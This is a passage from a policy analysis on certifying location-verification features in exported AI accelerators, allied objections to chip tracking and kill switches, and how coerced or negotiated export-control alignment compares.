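Taiwanese companies can get certificates abroad, as Nuvoton did, and Taiwan's government can accept foreign certificates without joining any agreement. Getting other states to accept Taiwanese certificates is harder. In 1999 the United States and Taiwan agreed, through the offices that serve as their unofficial embassies, to recognize each other's testing laboratories and accept their reports on telecommunications equipment (NIST's *Designation Requirements Chinese Taipei*). That agreement does not cover security certificates, but the two governments could use the same offices to arrange recognition for chips.

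### A location feature goes through evaluation

Suppose the five states agree that every exported accelerator must support delay-based location verification, in which a trusted server times the chip's signed reply. The example evaluation below follows the Common Criteria's division of work, but its requirements and numbers are illustrative.

1. **The profile.** Officials and companies write a protection profile with three main requirements. The chip's private key must never leave a secure block, even if an attacker opens the chip or measures its power use. The block must run only firmware that the maker has signed, and must refuse old versions with known flaws. The chip must also sign a challenge within 0.2 milliseconds of receiving it, which would add at most 30 km to the distance estimate.
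2. **The security target.** Nvidia writes a security target for one model, naming the exact hardware and firmware. It limits the evaluation to the secure block, so the laboratory does not have to examine the rest of the GPU.
3. **The laboratory.** Nvidia hires a laboratory in the Netherlands or Japan. Its staff study the design, try to extract the key and load altered firmware, and measure how long the chip takes to sign. They also check security where the chip is developed and made, which could mean visiting TSMC in Taiwan. European rules let laboratories reuse the results of site audits, so TSMC should not need a new audit for every customer.
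4. **The certificate.** The certifier reviews the laboratory's report. A Japanese certificate would come from IPA. A Dutch one would now be an EUCC certificate, valid for up to five years.
5. **Acceptance in Washington.** NIAP recognizes the certificate as far as the CCRA requires. BIS would probably have to write into its own regulations that such a certificate satisfies a licence condition, because NIAP and not BIS represents the United States in the arrangement.

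The landmark server would also need testing, and it would fit the European domain for hardware in a protective casing.

The profile could build on existing ones. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) lists recommended profiles for a secure block inside a larger chip and for the security modules in personal computers. It also lists one for the satellite-positioning unit of a digital tachograph, the device that records lorry drivers' hours. The tachograph is a useful precedent because some drivers and employers have reason to falsify its records. But the unit relies on satellite signals, so its profile would not cover the timing requirement.

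The EUCC regulation envisages new recognition agreements with countries outside the EU and lets member states, including the Netherlands, continue their existing arrangements only for a limited period. In the long run, the United States may therefore have to negotiate acceptance of Dutch certificates with the EU, even if the Dutch government is willing to make its own arrangement.

### Cost and speed

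Laboratories negotiate their fees privately with chip makers, so there is no standard price for an evaluation. The cost depends on how much of the chip the laboratory examines and how hard it tries to defeat its security. A smaller designer such as South Korea's FuriosaAI would pay more per chip than Nvidia, which can spread the cost over far more chips.

Writing a new profile can take longer than the year that the June 2026 draft of the Chip Security Act allows. The existing profile closest in subject to a location feature is the collaborative profile on dedicated security components. The group responsible for it published its first document for comment in December 2016 and version 1.0 of the profile in September 2020. Version 2.0 was still in draft in September 2024. A profile for printers and copiers took about 13 months from the first public draft in September 2021 to publication.

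Nvidia releases a new generation of accelerators roughly every year, so a slow evaluation could also produce a certificate for a chip that customers no longer want. The best solution is to keep the secure block the same across generations. Under the EU's December 2025 amendment, certifiers may cover a series of related products together, and a minor change does not require a new evaluation. Nvidia would still have to show that the new chip around the block did not weaken it.

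France and Germany also have quicker certifications, called CSPN and BSZ, in which the laboratory has a fixed amount of time for the evaluation. Under ANSSI's *BSZ CSPN mutual recognition agreement*, each country accepts the other's results. A certification of this kind might suit a first version of the location feature, while a slower evaluation looked for flaws that only a determined attacker would find.

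The EU amendment treats fixing an exploitable flaw as a major change, which requires re-evaluation. A data centre might then have to choose between certified firmware with a known flaw and repaired firmware without a certificate. A chip rule should let operators install the repair immediately and give the maker a deadline to get it certified.

### Certified products that failed

In October 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed a flaw called ROCA in security chips made by the German company Infineon. The chips generated encryption keys from prime numbers with a hidden pattern, so an attacker could work out a private key from the public one without physical access to the chip. Some of the affected chips had Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 identity cards.

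A similar flaw in an accelerator would defeat location verification by letting another computer impersonate the chip. The researchers estimated that breaking a common 2,048-bit key would cost $20,000 to $40,000, roughly the price of a high-end accelerator. That cost might have deterred smugglers in 2017, but it would fall as computing became cheaper.

In 2024 the French security company NinjaLab showed that evaluations had missed another flaw besides ROCA. Someone with physical access to certain Infineon chips could extract their signing keys by measuring electromagnetic emissions. By NinjaLab's count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level evaluations. This attack is closer than ROCA to what a chip smuggler would do, and laboratories are supposed to try attacks of this kind.

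These failures show that certification cannot be the only safeguard, although they do not prove evaluation useless, because nobody has a comparable count of the flaws that laboratories found before sale. The EUCC requires certificate holders to investigate possible vulnerabilities and report exploitable ones, and certifiers can suspend a certificate. States using certification for export control would also have to decide what happens to chips already in use. Stopping them all could shut down data centres whose operators had followed the rules, so requiring inspections until the maker repaired the flaw would be more sensible. The maker might be unable to repair a flaw in a key fixed at the factory.

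A Common Criteria certificate covers a chip's design and manufacturing process, but not every finished chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes testing a random sample of finished devices, for example one in a thousand. If someone had compromised 1,000 chips, testing at that rate would have about a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one.

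Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019, though it still accepts those issued by other members. It explained that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to its security and that demand was limited. This reasoning applies less well to a location feature, because an export-control agency needs to know whether one specific mechanism works.

### Opening the design

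O'Gara and colleagues note that companies worry about trade secrets, so chipmakers may not want to give laboratories the detailed design information they need at the higher assurance levels. The EUCC requires laboratories and certifiers to protect this information. The EU publishes the security target of each certified product, but makers can normally describe their security claims there without revealing the circuits.

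Companies could also use a secure block whose design is already public. Aarne and Petrie suggest building on projects such as Caliptra, an open design that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started. They expect open, unhurried review to produce more secure chips than commercial development, because chip companies rush to release new products and most buyers cannot judge how secure those products are. The block's physical protection would still be hard to evaluate, since engineers know less about proving that a casing resists attack than about checking a circuit design.

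### Whether a state would trust another's certificate

The United States uses foreign evaluations. Atsec says it completed more than 238 evaluations under the Swedish, German and Italian schemes, and that 52 of the products appear on NIAP's list. The list includes products from 33 of about 91 Swedish evaluations but only 4 of about 122 German ones. NIAP did not necessarily reject the other products, since their makers may never have applied.

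These listings are weaker evidence for a feature that enforces export controls. The buyer bears much of the risk if a foreign laboratory misses a flaw in a router, but a missed flaw in a location feature can let chips reach China. American officials may suspect that a foreign certifier has less reason than they do to prevent that. BIS's January 2026 rule on sales to China already requires testing by an independent laboratory in the United States, which suggests that Washington would want the same for location checks.

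But the United States may not have the best experience for the hardest tests. *Common Criteria*, sec-certs' list of about 7,000 certificates, shows French identity-card software with EAL5+ certificates from mid-2026 next to an American certificate for Juniper network software at EAL1. One page of examples is weak evidence about a whole system, and American evaluators rely more on detailed profiles than on high assurance levels. Still, European laboratories have specialized for decades in attacking small security chips, and BIS would probably benefit from using them.

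Governments have kept some exceptions to mutual recognition. The earlier European agreement, SOG-IS's *Accord SOG IS de 1999* (1999), let members refuse a certificate when they were considering a product for protecting classified information. Commercial accelerators usually fall outside that exception, but a state could ask for a similar one for export controls. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* advises buyers to consider the maker's reputation and country of origin as well as the evaluation when judging risk.

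Allied buyers who distrust American tracking features may also refuse to accept an American certificate as proof that a chip has no hidden access. Aarne and Petrie point to long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that states review a design together and make its designers justify each choice, which would make a hidden weakness harder to introduce.

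The five states could combine these ideas. One laboratory would do the main evaluation, experts from the other governments could watch the tests and read the full report, and each state could repeat a few attacks on chips it chose at random. Nvidia would go through one complete evaluation instead of five, and BIS would not have to rely entirely on a Dutch or Japanese certifier. A state could still refuse a certificate, but it would have to show the others what had gone wrong.

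They could do this outside the CCRA, since within it they would have to win over many other governments. Until April 2028, India chairs the board that develops the standard, according to New Kerala's *India to chair Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB) from 2026 to 2028* (2026). A smaller agreement would be quicker to negotiate and could include Taiwan, though Malaysia and Singapore would then have to accept its certificates separately.

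Using the Common Criteria's language would also make the profile understandable to states outside the CCRA. China and Russia are not members, but 李 reports that both have adopted national standards derived from the Common Criteria and have their own laboratories. If China agreed to location checks on its own accelerators, Chinese laboratories could evaluate them against the same profile. The United States would be unlikely to accept the results without testing the chips itself, and China would probably want to test American chips too.

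## Objections to American tracking of chips in allied countries

Governments and companies affected by a location feature may object to it even if it has been thoroughly tested. Nvidia's requirement of 30 November 2026 is the first real case. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes Nvidia as saying that its Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". A company in Amsterdam or Tokyo that specializes in renting out Nvidia GPUs will therefore have to run software that reports to an American company and supports audits by an American agency.

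Nvidia has given no start date and has not explained how it will check locations during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid (2026), an Italian technology site. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for refusing. Some of the objections are therefore about what the tool might become.

### Who has objected so far

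The governments of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan do not appear to have objected publicly to location tracking. Dutch ministers have criticized the MATCH Act, but that bill concerns chipmaking machines. European officials and companies often complain about dependence on American cloud services, but rarely about chip tracking. The four governments' silence does not show that they consent, since Nvidia's requirement was only days old in early December and they may prefer to complain in private.

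The most explicit objections have come from China's internet regulator, from an American policy group and, in 2025, from Nvidia itself.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, to help prevent illegal re-exports, according to the technology site Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking*. Malaysia is not one of the four allies, but his request suggests that a host government may object less to the collection of data than to having no access to it.

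### Control over allied infrastructure

Some critics fear that tracking would give foreigners a say over data centres on allied soil. ActuIA's *Foster Bill*, an article from the French AI trade press, calls tracking a significant obstacle to every country's technological sovereignty. European policy on cloud services is better evidence than this journalist's judgement. The Dutch government blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider that supports the national login system. Biometric Update's *From data residency to tech sovereignty* explains that the government was worried about having an American parent company behind a vital service, although nobody had accused Kyndryl of misusing data.

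The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities compel companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law with four levels of cloud sovereignty. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) argues that American providers cannot meet the proposed law's standards for sensitive government work while the CLOUD Act applies to them.

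These disputes are about who can read government data or switch off a service, so they do not prove that Europeans would reject location checks. But they put European neoclouds in an awkward position, because some customers choose them to avoid dependence on American companies. The EU's Data Act also requires measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU when that access would conflict with European law. GPU readings are mostly non-personal data. Whether a Dutch company could lawfully send them to Nvidia for an American audit may depend on the contract and on what BIS asks for.

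The requirement also treats companies unequally. It covers neoclouds from outside the United States, so it presumably applies to Amsterdam-based Nebius but not to its American competitor CoreWeave, even in CoreWeave's European data centres. This is probably the strongest part of the sovereignty objection, because a smuggler could steal chips from either company.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act, including the American advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, reply that companies, not the government, would have to prove where their chips are. This fairly describes who would do the work, but the companies would have to prove the locations to an American agency.

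### What the data could reveal

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group that opposes the bill, warns that an attacker who broke into the location system could locate chips used by governments, armed forces and businesses in allied countries. TecnoAndroid says the transfer of data to Nvidia is an open question for European cloud providers, but cites no provider that has complained.

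Supporters answer that identifying only the country a chip is in reveals little. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* describes country-level location as the aim of an early proposal. This answer is persuasive for most commercial data centres, because the exporter already has the delivery address, and so does BIS if the sale needed a licence. For chips delivered to Japan, a location signal would add only that they were still in the country.

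Fleet Intelligence collects much more than that. Nvidia says the software measures power use, temperature, memory bandwidth, errors and how busy each GPU is. Nvidia does not claim that the software reads customers' models or files, but someone with these measurements could still infer a good deal about a customer's business. If power use and traffic between chips rose sharply across 10,000 GPUs and stayed high for two months, a competitor might conclude that a customer was training a large model. A long idle period could reveal that a cloud company was short of business and might accept a lower price. Nvidia sells to competing cloud companies and has invested in some of them, so customers have a reason to ask who inside Nvidia can see the data.

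Kit Conklin's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, published by the Atlantic Council, says delay-based checks can confirm a chip's location without monitoring what its users do. That is true of the method, but not of every use its supporters propose. For example, Conklin also recommends that BIS monitor which foreign companies use the computing power of tracked chips.

Many military sites are disconnected from outside networks and could not send readings to Nvidia. Supporters point out that the bill accepts on-site audits instead. An audit would keep the network closed but bring inspectors into the building, so an ally would probably want its own officials to carry it out. Nvidia's requirement applies to neoclouds, so it should not affect a defence ministry that runs its own chips unless the ministry also rents from a neocloud.

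### New security flaws

Any mechanism added to a chip can have flaws, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears that attackers could use a location mechanism to disrupt the systems that contain the chips. The center's main precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting the government decrypt them with stored keys. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the chip in 1994, and it was never widely adopted.

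The flaw Blaze found in Clipper let users keep the encryption and shut the government out; the Center is wrong to say that it allowed unauthorized access. The device sent a block of data that identified the key to the government, but only a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, protected that block. A user trying random blocks would need less than an hour on average to find one that the receiving device would accept. Clipper is therefore better evidence that determined users will defeat an enforcement feature than that such a feature lets attackers in.

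A closer precedent is the attack on Orion, a network-monitoring product made by the American company SolarWinds. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an Orion update. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the attackers used it to spy on several US government agencies. Nvidia says its own monitoring agent only reads data and cannot change a GPU's configuration, but a tampered version could do anything the server's permissions allowed.

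Operators can reduce this risk by giving the agent few permissions and checking each update before installing it. Some companies evidently consider tracking worth the risk. Two of Reuters's sources said that Alphabet, Google's parent, tracks its own AI chips to guard against theft, though it has the advantage of controlling the whole system.

The Center also argues that a location mechanism would need extra components and use more power. This argument is unconvincing for delay-based checks, which need only an occasional signature made with a key already in the chip.

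Some customers would take on the added risk without getting a reliable check. Nvidia's software runs on its older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but its attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

### From locating a chip to disabling it

Many critics fear that governments will go beyond tracking chips' location. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a reduced-performance chip made for the Chinese market. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked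 the company for an explanation and supporting documents.

The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor, meaning a hidden way into the chip, and Nvidia denied that one existed. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese accelerators, and the summons came only about two weeks after Washington had let Nvidia resume H20 sales, according to CTV News. The accusation is weak evidence that the H20 has a backdoor. But it shows that a proposal in Congress can damage confidence in chips that lack the proposed feature, and a competitor could use the same argument with buyers in allied countries.

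Days later Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which said that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia compared a kill switch, which disables a device remotely, to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It accepted "optional software features, controlled by the user", which it considered quite different from controls built into hardware.

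When Nvidia announced its monitoring service in December 2025, it said the service would be opt-in and that customers would install it themselves. Less than a year later, the company made it compulsory for foreign neoclouds. The tool is still software, and nothing suggests that it can turn a GPU off, so Nvidia has not broken its promise about kill switches. But the change gives allies a good reason not to rely on a company's current policy.

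The Senate's version of the Chip Security Act gave critics better grounds for concern, because it called for a study of ways to alter illegally acquired chips. It required only a study, so the Center for Cybersecurity Policy overstates the case when it says this would in effect put a kill switch in American chips. Still, a chip that can be disabled after a theft could also be disabled in a customer's data centre. The June 2026 draft dropped that part of the study, so supporters can fairly say that the current bill is only about locating chips.

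Representative Bill Foster's plan would go further. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted rules to prevent chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. He now intends to propose operating licences next year. He has not published a design, but earlier research proposals suggest how such a licence could work:

1. The manufacturer stores a licensing authority's public key in the chip.
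2. The authority issues a licence that names the chip and sets an expiry date or a maximum amount of computing, and signs it with its private key.
3. The chip checks the signature, its own identity and the limit.
4. If the licence is missing or used up, the chip refuses to run or runs slowly.

This would address a weakness of location checks, which cannot find a smuggled chip in a disconnected data centre. Such a chip would eventually stop working. However, the design is harder to secure than a signed reply, because it must prevent the owner from resetting the chip's clock or counter.

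The licensing authority could, however, shut down a data centre in an allied country just by not renewing its licences. If each licence lasted 90 days and the expiry dates were evenly spread, a third of the chips would stop within 30 days and all of them within 90. Allies could object to this power even if they accepted everything in the current bill.

### Hidden trackers and Crypto AG

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had tracked some chips without telling the buyers, by hiding location trackers in some shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers. Most of the trackers were in the packaging but some were inside the servers, according to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that some were the size of a smartphone.

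The evidence for the trackers comes from unnamed sources. Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that five people in the server supply chain knew of the trackers but did not know who had installed them or where. It adds that Reuters could not determine how often the authorities used them. The US government had not officially confirmed the practice when The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* appeared.

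The reported trackers were placed in particular shipments under investigation, and American police have used similar devices for decades. The reported trackers are not evidence of a backdoor in the chips, but they limit what an allied buyer can conclude from a company's denial. Nvidia has said that it does not install secret tracking devices in its products, which can be true even if a government agency adds one during shipping.

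The best-known case of a hidden feature in equipment sold to allies involves Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made encryption machines for governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. They had some machines designed so that their encryption looked sound but was much easier for American and German codebreakers to break. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the full story in 2020, using internal histories from both agencies.

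The company sold to more than 100 countries, including NATO members such as Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey. The Washington Post's list of customers also includes Japan and South Korea. According to the agencies' histories, the Germans were surprised at how willing the Americans were to spy on allies. The Netherlands benefited from the weakness because it belonged to a group of European intelligence services that shared methods for reading the messages.

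Customers were unlikely to detect the weakness through ordinary use, and most of Crypto AG's staff did not know who owned the company. In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, after American codebreakers found they could no longer read Syria's messages. He had apparently repaired the Syrian machines on his own initiative.

A publicly known location check is very different, because buyers know its purpose and can refuse it. The affair is therefore poor evidence that Washington would abuse such a check. But it strongly suggests that buyers need to be able to examine the design themselves, because allied status and a supplier's assurances are not enough. It also suggests that a third country might not be reassured if the Netherlands or Japan helped to run the system.

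### Leverage in unrelated disputes

European cloud executives worry that Washington could use technology to pressure allies over other matters. In *Europe's cloud sovereignty push gains ground, but US hyperscalers remain dominant*, Berro and Ersen quote Markus Noga of the German provider IONOS, who says the real value of a sovereign service is "not being subject to a kill switch". Christine Knackfuss-Nikolic of T-Systems, another German company, cites the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which temporarily lost access to some Microsoft services. The court's prosecutor reportedly lost his email account in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole.

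Both executives sell alternatives to American cloud services, and neither was discussing chip tracking. The example is still relevant because the sanctions arose from a dispute over the court's investigations and had nothing to do with technology.

Location data alone would add little to the leverage the United States already has. Nvidia has offered Southeast Asian cloud companies preferred access to chips if they register with Fleet Intelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia has also stopped shipments to four countries in the region because of the November rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. But an ally that loses access to new chips can keep running the ones it owns. An operating licence would remove that protection, so allies have much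 more reason to fear American leverage from licences than from location checks.

Supporters emphasize rewards. Under what Conklin calls "trusted trade", companies that can show where their chips are would export with fewer obstacles. So far, the United States has mostly based easier treatment on who owns a data centre, as in BIS's November rule, rather than on whether the owner verifies its chips. Lighter licensing for verified buyers would answer the charge of discrimination well, but only if BIS put it in the regulations.

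### Designs that could reduce distrust

Governments could answer several of these objections through the system's design. The table is an analysis of what each measure would achieve, not a description of an existing plan.

| Design | What it would settle | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source agent | Buyers could check what the software collects and sends | What Nvidia does with the data, and any flaw in the chip itself |
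| Coarse location | The server would report only the country, not the building | Other readings, unless the agent stopped collecting them |
| Servers run by the host state | Measurements would stay under local law | American suspicion that the host might falsify them |
| Joint control of keys | Neither government could secretly change the chip's firmware | Delays if one of them refused an urgent repair |
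| Logs open to both governments | Each could see who had consulted the data and why | The risk that someone would warn a suspect |
| Legal bar on shutdown | Officials could not lawfully disable an ally's chips | A later change in the law |

Nvidia already publishes its agent's source code, and customers can inspect a sample of the output before sending anything. A cautious operator would also compile its own copy from that code, to be sure that the program it runs matches the published version. The operator could then remove readings unrelated to location, if Nvidia allowed this.

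European buyers sometimes accept American technology under partly local control. For example, the European Commission chose a venture between Google and the French company Thales for one of its sovereign-cloud programmes. For chips, a Japanese agency could similarly run the landmark server in Osaka and tell BIS only whether each chip was in Japan.

BIS would need a way to catch a dishonest server. It could keep a few test chips at secret locations and have them answer challenges without revealing which chips were the test chips. A test chip in Guam, about 2,540 km from Osaka, could not reply in less than about 17 milliseconds, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. If the Osaka server reported a reply time of 5 milliseconds for that chip, BIS would know the timing was false.

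If two governments jointly control a chip's keys, firmware updates should require signatures from both, so that neither can add a shutdown function alone. If operating licences had the same rule, either government could stop the chips by refusing to sign. It would be safer to let either government renew a licence but require both to revoke one. The United States might reject this arrangement because an ally could keep renewing licences for chips that had gone missing.

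Shared logs would address complaints like the one Malaysia's minister has made, because the host government would see the same records as BIS. Each entry could include a cryptographic summary of the previous one, which would expose any later deletion. In criminal cases, the two governments could agree to delay disclosure for a few months.

Congress could most easily add a legal bar on shutdown while the Chip Security Act is still a draft. The June 2026 text says only that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch. Congress could go further and forbid Commerce from requiring one in chips that allied buyers had acquired lawfully. Foster's proposal would then need an explicit exception, and allies could object before Congress granted it.

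## Coerced and negotiated alignment compared

Governments have aligned their export and security rules under threat, through negotiation, or both. In this section, alignment is coerced if one state imposes a rule on others or threatens to penalize them for refusing, and negotiated if the others could refuse without a penalty. The table begins with the cases in which foreign governments had the least say.

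| Case | Proposed by | Who could refuse | Cost of refusing | Time to adoption | Enforcement | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian pipeline sanctions, 1982 | United States | Nobody formally, but European governments defied them | Companies lost American goods | Immediate | Did not stop deliveries | Under five months |
| Chip rule for Huawei, 2020 | United States | No foreign government | Loss of American technology | Within the year | TSMC stopped direct sales, but some chips reportedly got through | Over six years so far |
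| AI diffusion rule, 2025 | United States | No foreign government | Loss of easier access to accelerators | Immediate on paper | None | Four months, until BIS gave up enforcing it |
| Foundry rule, 2025, tightened in 2026 | United States | No foreign government | Loss of American technology | Days, for the 2026 version | Foundries reportedly paused deliveries; earlier record unclear | Almost two years so far |
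| COCOM, 1950 | Mainly the United States | Any member | Threatened loss of aid, never carried out | Unclear | Each state policed its own firms, unevenly | 44 years |
| Dutch and Japanese equipment controls, 2023 | United States | Both governments | Reported pressure, no public penalty | 9 to 11 months after the American rules | Narrower than the American rules; violations unknown | Over three years so far, and extended |
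| Supercomputer arrangement, 1984 | United States | Either government | None known | At most a few years | Few known diversions | About 12 years |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | Seven supplier states | Any member | None formally | About three years to the first guidelines | International inspectors check buyers; disputed exceptions | Over 50 years so far |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996 | 33 founding states | Any member | None formally | Up to three years for a new entry | Varies by state | 30 years so far |
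| Common Criteria recognition, 1990s | United States, Canada and European states | Any state, by not joining | None | Unclear | Certifiers review laboratories, but some flaws got through | Over 25 years so far, narrowed in 2014 |

The comparison omits the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and Nvidia's tracking requirement because they have no results yet. The ten cases are also prominent ones rather than a random sample, so they would not include threats that worked in private.

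In the table, rules that needed no foreign consent started within a year, whereas rules that needed consensus could take about three years. All the arrangements that have lasted for decades gave members a way to refuse. But the oldest coerced rule still in force dates only from 2020, so it has not had time to last that long.

Several cases fit neither type. COCOM's members could veto decisions, but an American law put their aid at risk. The Netherlands and Japan wrote their own controls in 2023 under American pressure, though the Dutch also had their own security reasons. After the Toshiba affair, the United States used trade penalties to make Japan enforce a rule it had already accepted.

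Nvidia also used both incentives and compulsion. It first rewarded cloud companies in Southeast Asia for registering with its location tool, then required all foreign neoclouds to use it.

The MATCH Act would formalize this kind of mixture of negotiation and coercion. The United States would hold talks first, then impose its own controls on any ally that had not agreed by the deadline. CSIS calls this approach "a mandate rather than a partnership".

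### Speed

Coercion brings a rule into force faster than negotiation. The diffusion rule took legal effect the day BIS announced it, while the nuclear suppliers needed about three years to publish their first guidelines.

A rule that takes effect quickly does not always make companies comply. The pipeline sanctions applied at once but failed to stop deliveries. BIS dropped the diffusion rule before it had made any data centre prove where its chips were. The foundry rule is the best example of coercion producing quick compliance, if the reports about TSMC and Samsung are right.

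Negotiation can also be quick. The Dutch and Japanese controls took effect six to eight months after the January 2023 understanding.

The number of states involved may therefore matter more than whether anyone made threats. The slowest cases in the table needed several governments, or dozens, to agree, while the fastest needed only one, though American officials had still spent about a year preparing the diffusion rule.

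Research on sanctions gives some support to the idea that allies yield to pressure. Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) combined a statistical analysis of past sanctions with case studies of Russian pressure on other former Soviet states. It found that governments threaten adversaries more readily but get larger concessions from allies, who worry less that a concession will be used against them later. The underlying data are disputed, and Robert Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) re-examined 40 cases that an influential dataset counted as successes and accepted only five. Both works studied sanctions in general, and making an ally copy a technical rule is a rather different aim.

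### Enforcement and duration

The pipeline sanctions and the diffusion rule support the claim that states enforce coerced rules less well and abandon them sooner. The Huawei rule is the main counterexample, because TSMC complied and the rule has stayed in force through two changes of president. American pressure also improved enforcement in Japan after the Toshiba affair.

Negotiated rules can fail too. COCOM's stricter list for China collapsed in 1957 after Britain abandoned it. The United States later reinterpreted the Missile Technology Control Regime's drone rules to sell more drones.

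The two coerced rules failed for different reasons. The 1982 rule failed because European governments ordered their companies to deliver, whereas Taiwan never told TSMC to keep supplying Huawei. The diffusion rule ended because a new American administration disliked it. Neither case shows allied officials enforcing a rule half-heartedly because Washington had imposed it.

Such reluctance would be hard to measure anyway, because a strict customs service may catch more smugglers and so look worse than a lax one.

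In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), Lisa Martin used statistics on sanctions since 1945 and case studies that included the pipeline dispute. She found that other states cooperated more when the leading state bore significant costs itself and when it worked through an international institution. Her finding suggests that allies would be more willing to support a location rule if it also applied to data centres in the United States, which the Chip Security Act exempts.

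Companies' costs also matter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a game-theoretic model of export controls by Yoon and colleagues. In the model, very strict controls push a rival to develop its own technology, while very lenient ones allow persistent evasion. Controls work best when the companies subject to them can afford to comply. This result comes from a model rather than compliance data, but it applies to negotiated rules as much as to coerced ones. It may help explain why the Dutch and Japanese controls, which still allow substantial trade with China, have lasted.

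### Reusing an export-control feature to verify a treaty

Governments may one day agree to limit how they develop AI, for instance by capping the computing power used to train a single model. They would need to check compliance, and by then many data centres might contain accelerators with a location feature. Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test methods that could later support such an agreement.

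The two purposes overlap considerably. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and four include kill switches. The paper assesses technical feasibility and deliberately leaves out objections based on sovereignty, so it does not show that states would accept a registry.

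Acceptance would depend on the feature's legitimacy. For the feature to be legitimate, the states bound by the rule must have agreed to it, and nobody can be able to change it without their agreement. Those states must also be able to confirm for themselves that the feature does what the rule requires and nothing more.

A mechanism can have its users' consent without being open to their inspection, and vice versa. Crypto AG's customers chose to buy its encryption machines but could not easily detect the weakness in them. Nvidia publishes the source code of its monitoring agent, but foreign neoclouds had no say in whether they had to install it.

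**Why treaties need more trust than export controls**

Aarne and Petrie argue that hardware for enforcing one state's export controls does not need to be internationally trustworthy, although openness about how it works would help sales. The United States would set the rule, approve the mechanism and act on the results, so it is the main party that has to believe them. In an agreement between rivals, each side has to believe reports about the other's chips. China, for example, would have to trust signals from accelerators in the United States, even though the American government might have a motive to falsify them.

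With delay-based location verification, for example, a smuggler would have to extract a chip's private key to fake its location, but a government with influence over the manufacturer could have it put the same key into two devices. The government could then leave one device at the declared data centre to answer every challenge promptly and correctly, and use the other at a secret site.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with relying on features built into chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the cheaters will be well-resourced governments and expect on-chip location checks to need better protection against tampering. They note that inspectors could start counting chips in person immediately if governments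 let them in.

Ansari predicts that other countries will reject any design that gives one state enforcement power, however good the technology is. The prediction is based on a literature review, and no government has yet had to decide whether to accept such a design. China's suspicion of the H20 is consistent with the prediction.

However, China might object just as strongly to a rule that the allies had negotiated freely. O'Gara and colleagues envisage rules "agreed by democratic nations", a group that excludes China. Beijing would care little whether Washington had coerced the Netherlands and Japan or negotiated with them if it rejected a location feature because the United States and its allies controlled it. Coercion is more likely to affect the allies' willingness to use the feature under a treaty.

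**The example of nuclear safeguards**

Others could reply that states care more about whether they can inspect a mechanism than about where it came from. The history of nuclear safeguards is probably the best example. In the 1950s the United States was the dominant supplier of reactors and fuel, and it made inspection by American officials a condition of sale in its bilateral agreements, much as it might now do with location checks. India objected that nuclear safeguards would fall only on countries that needed outside help.

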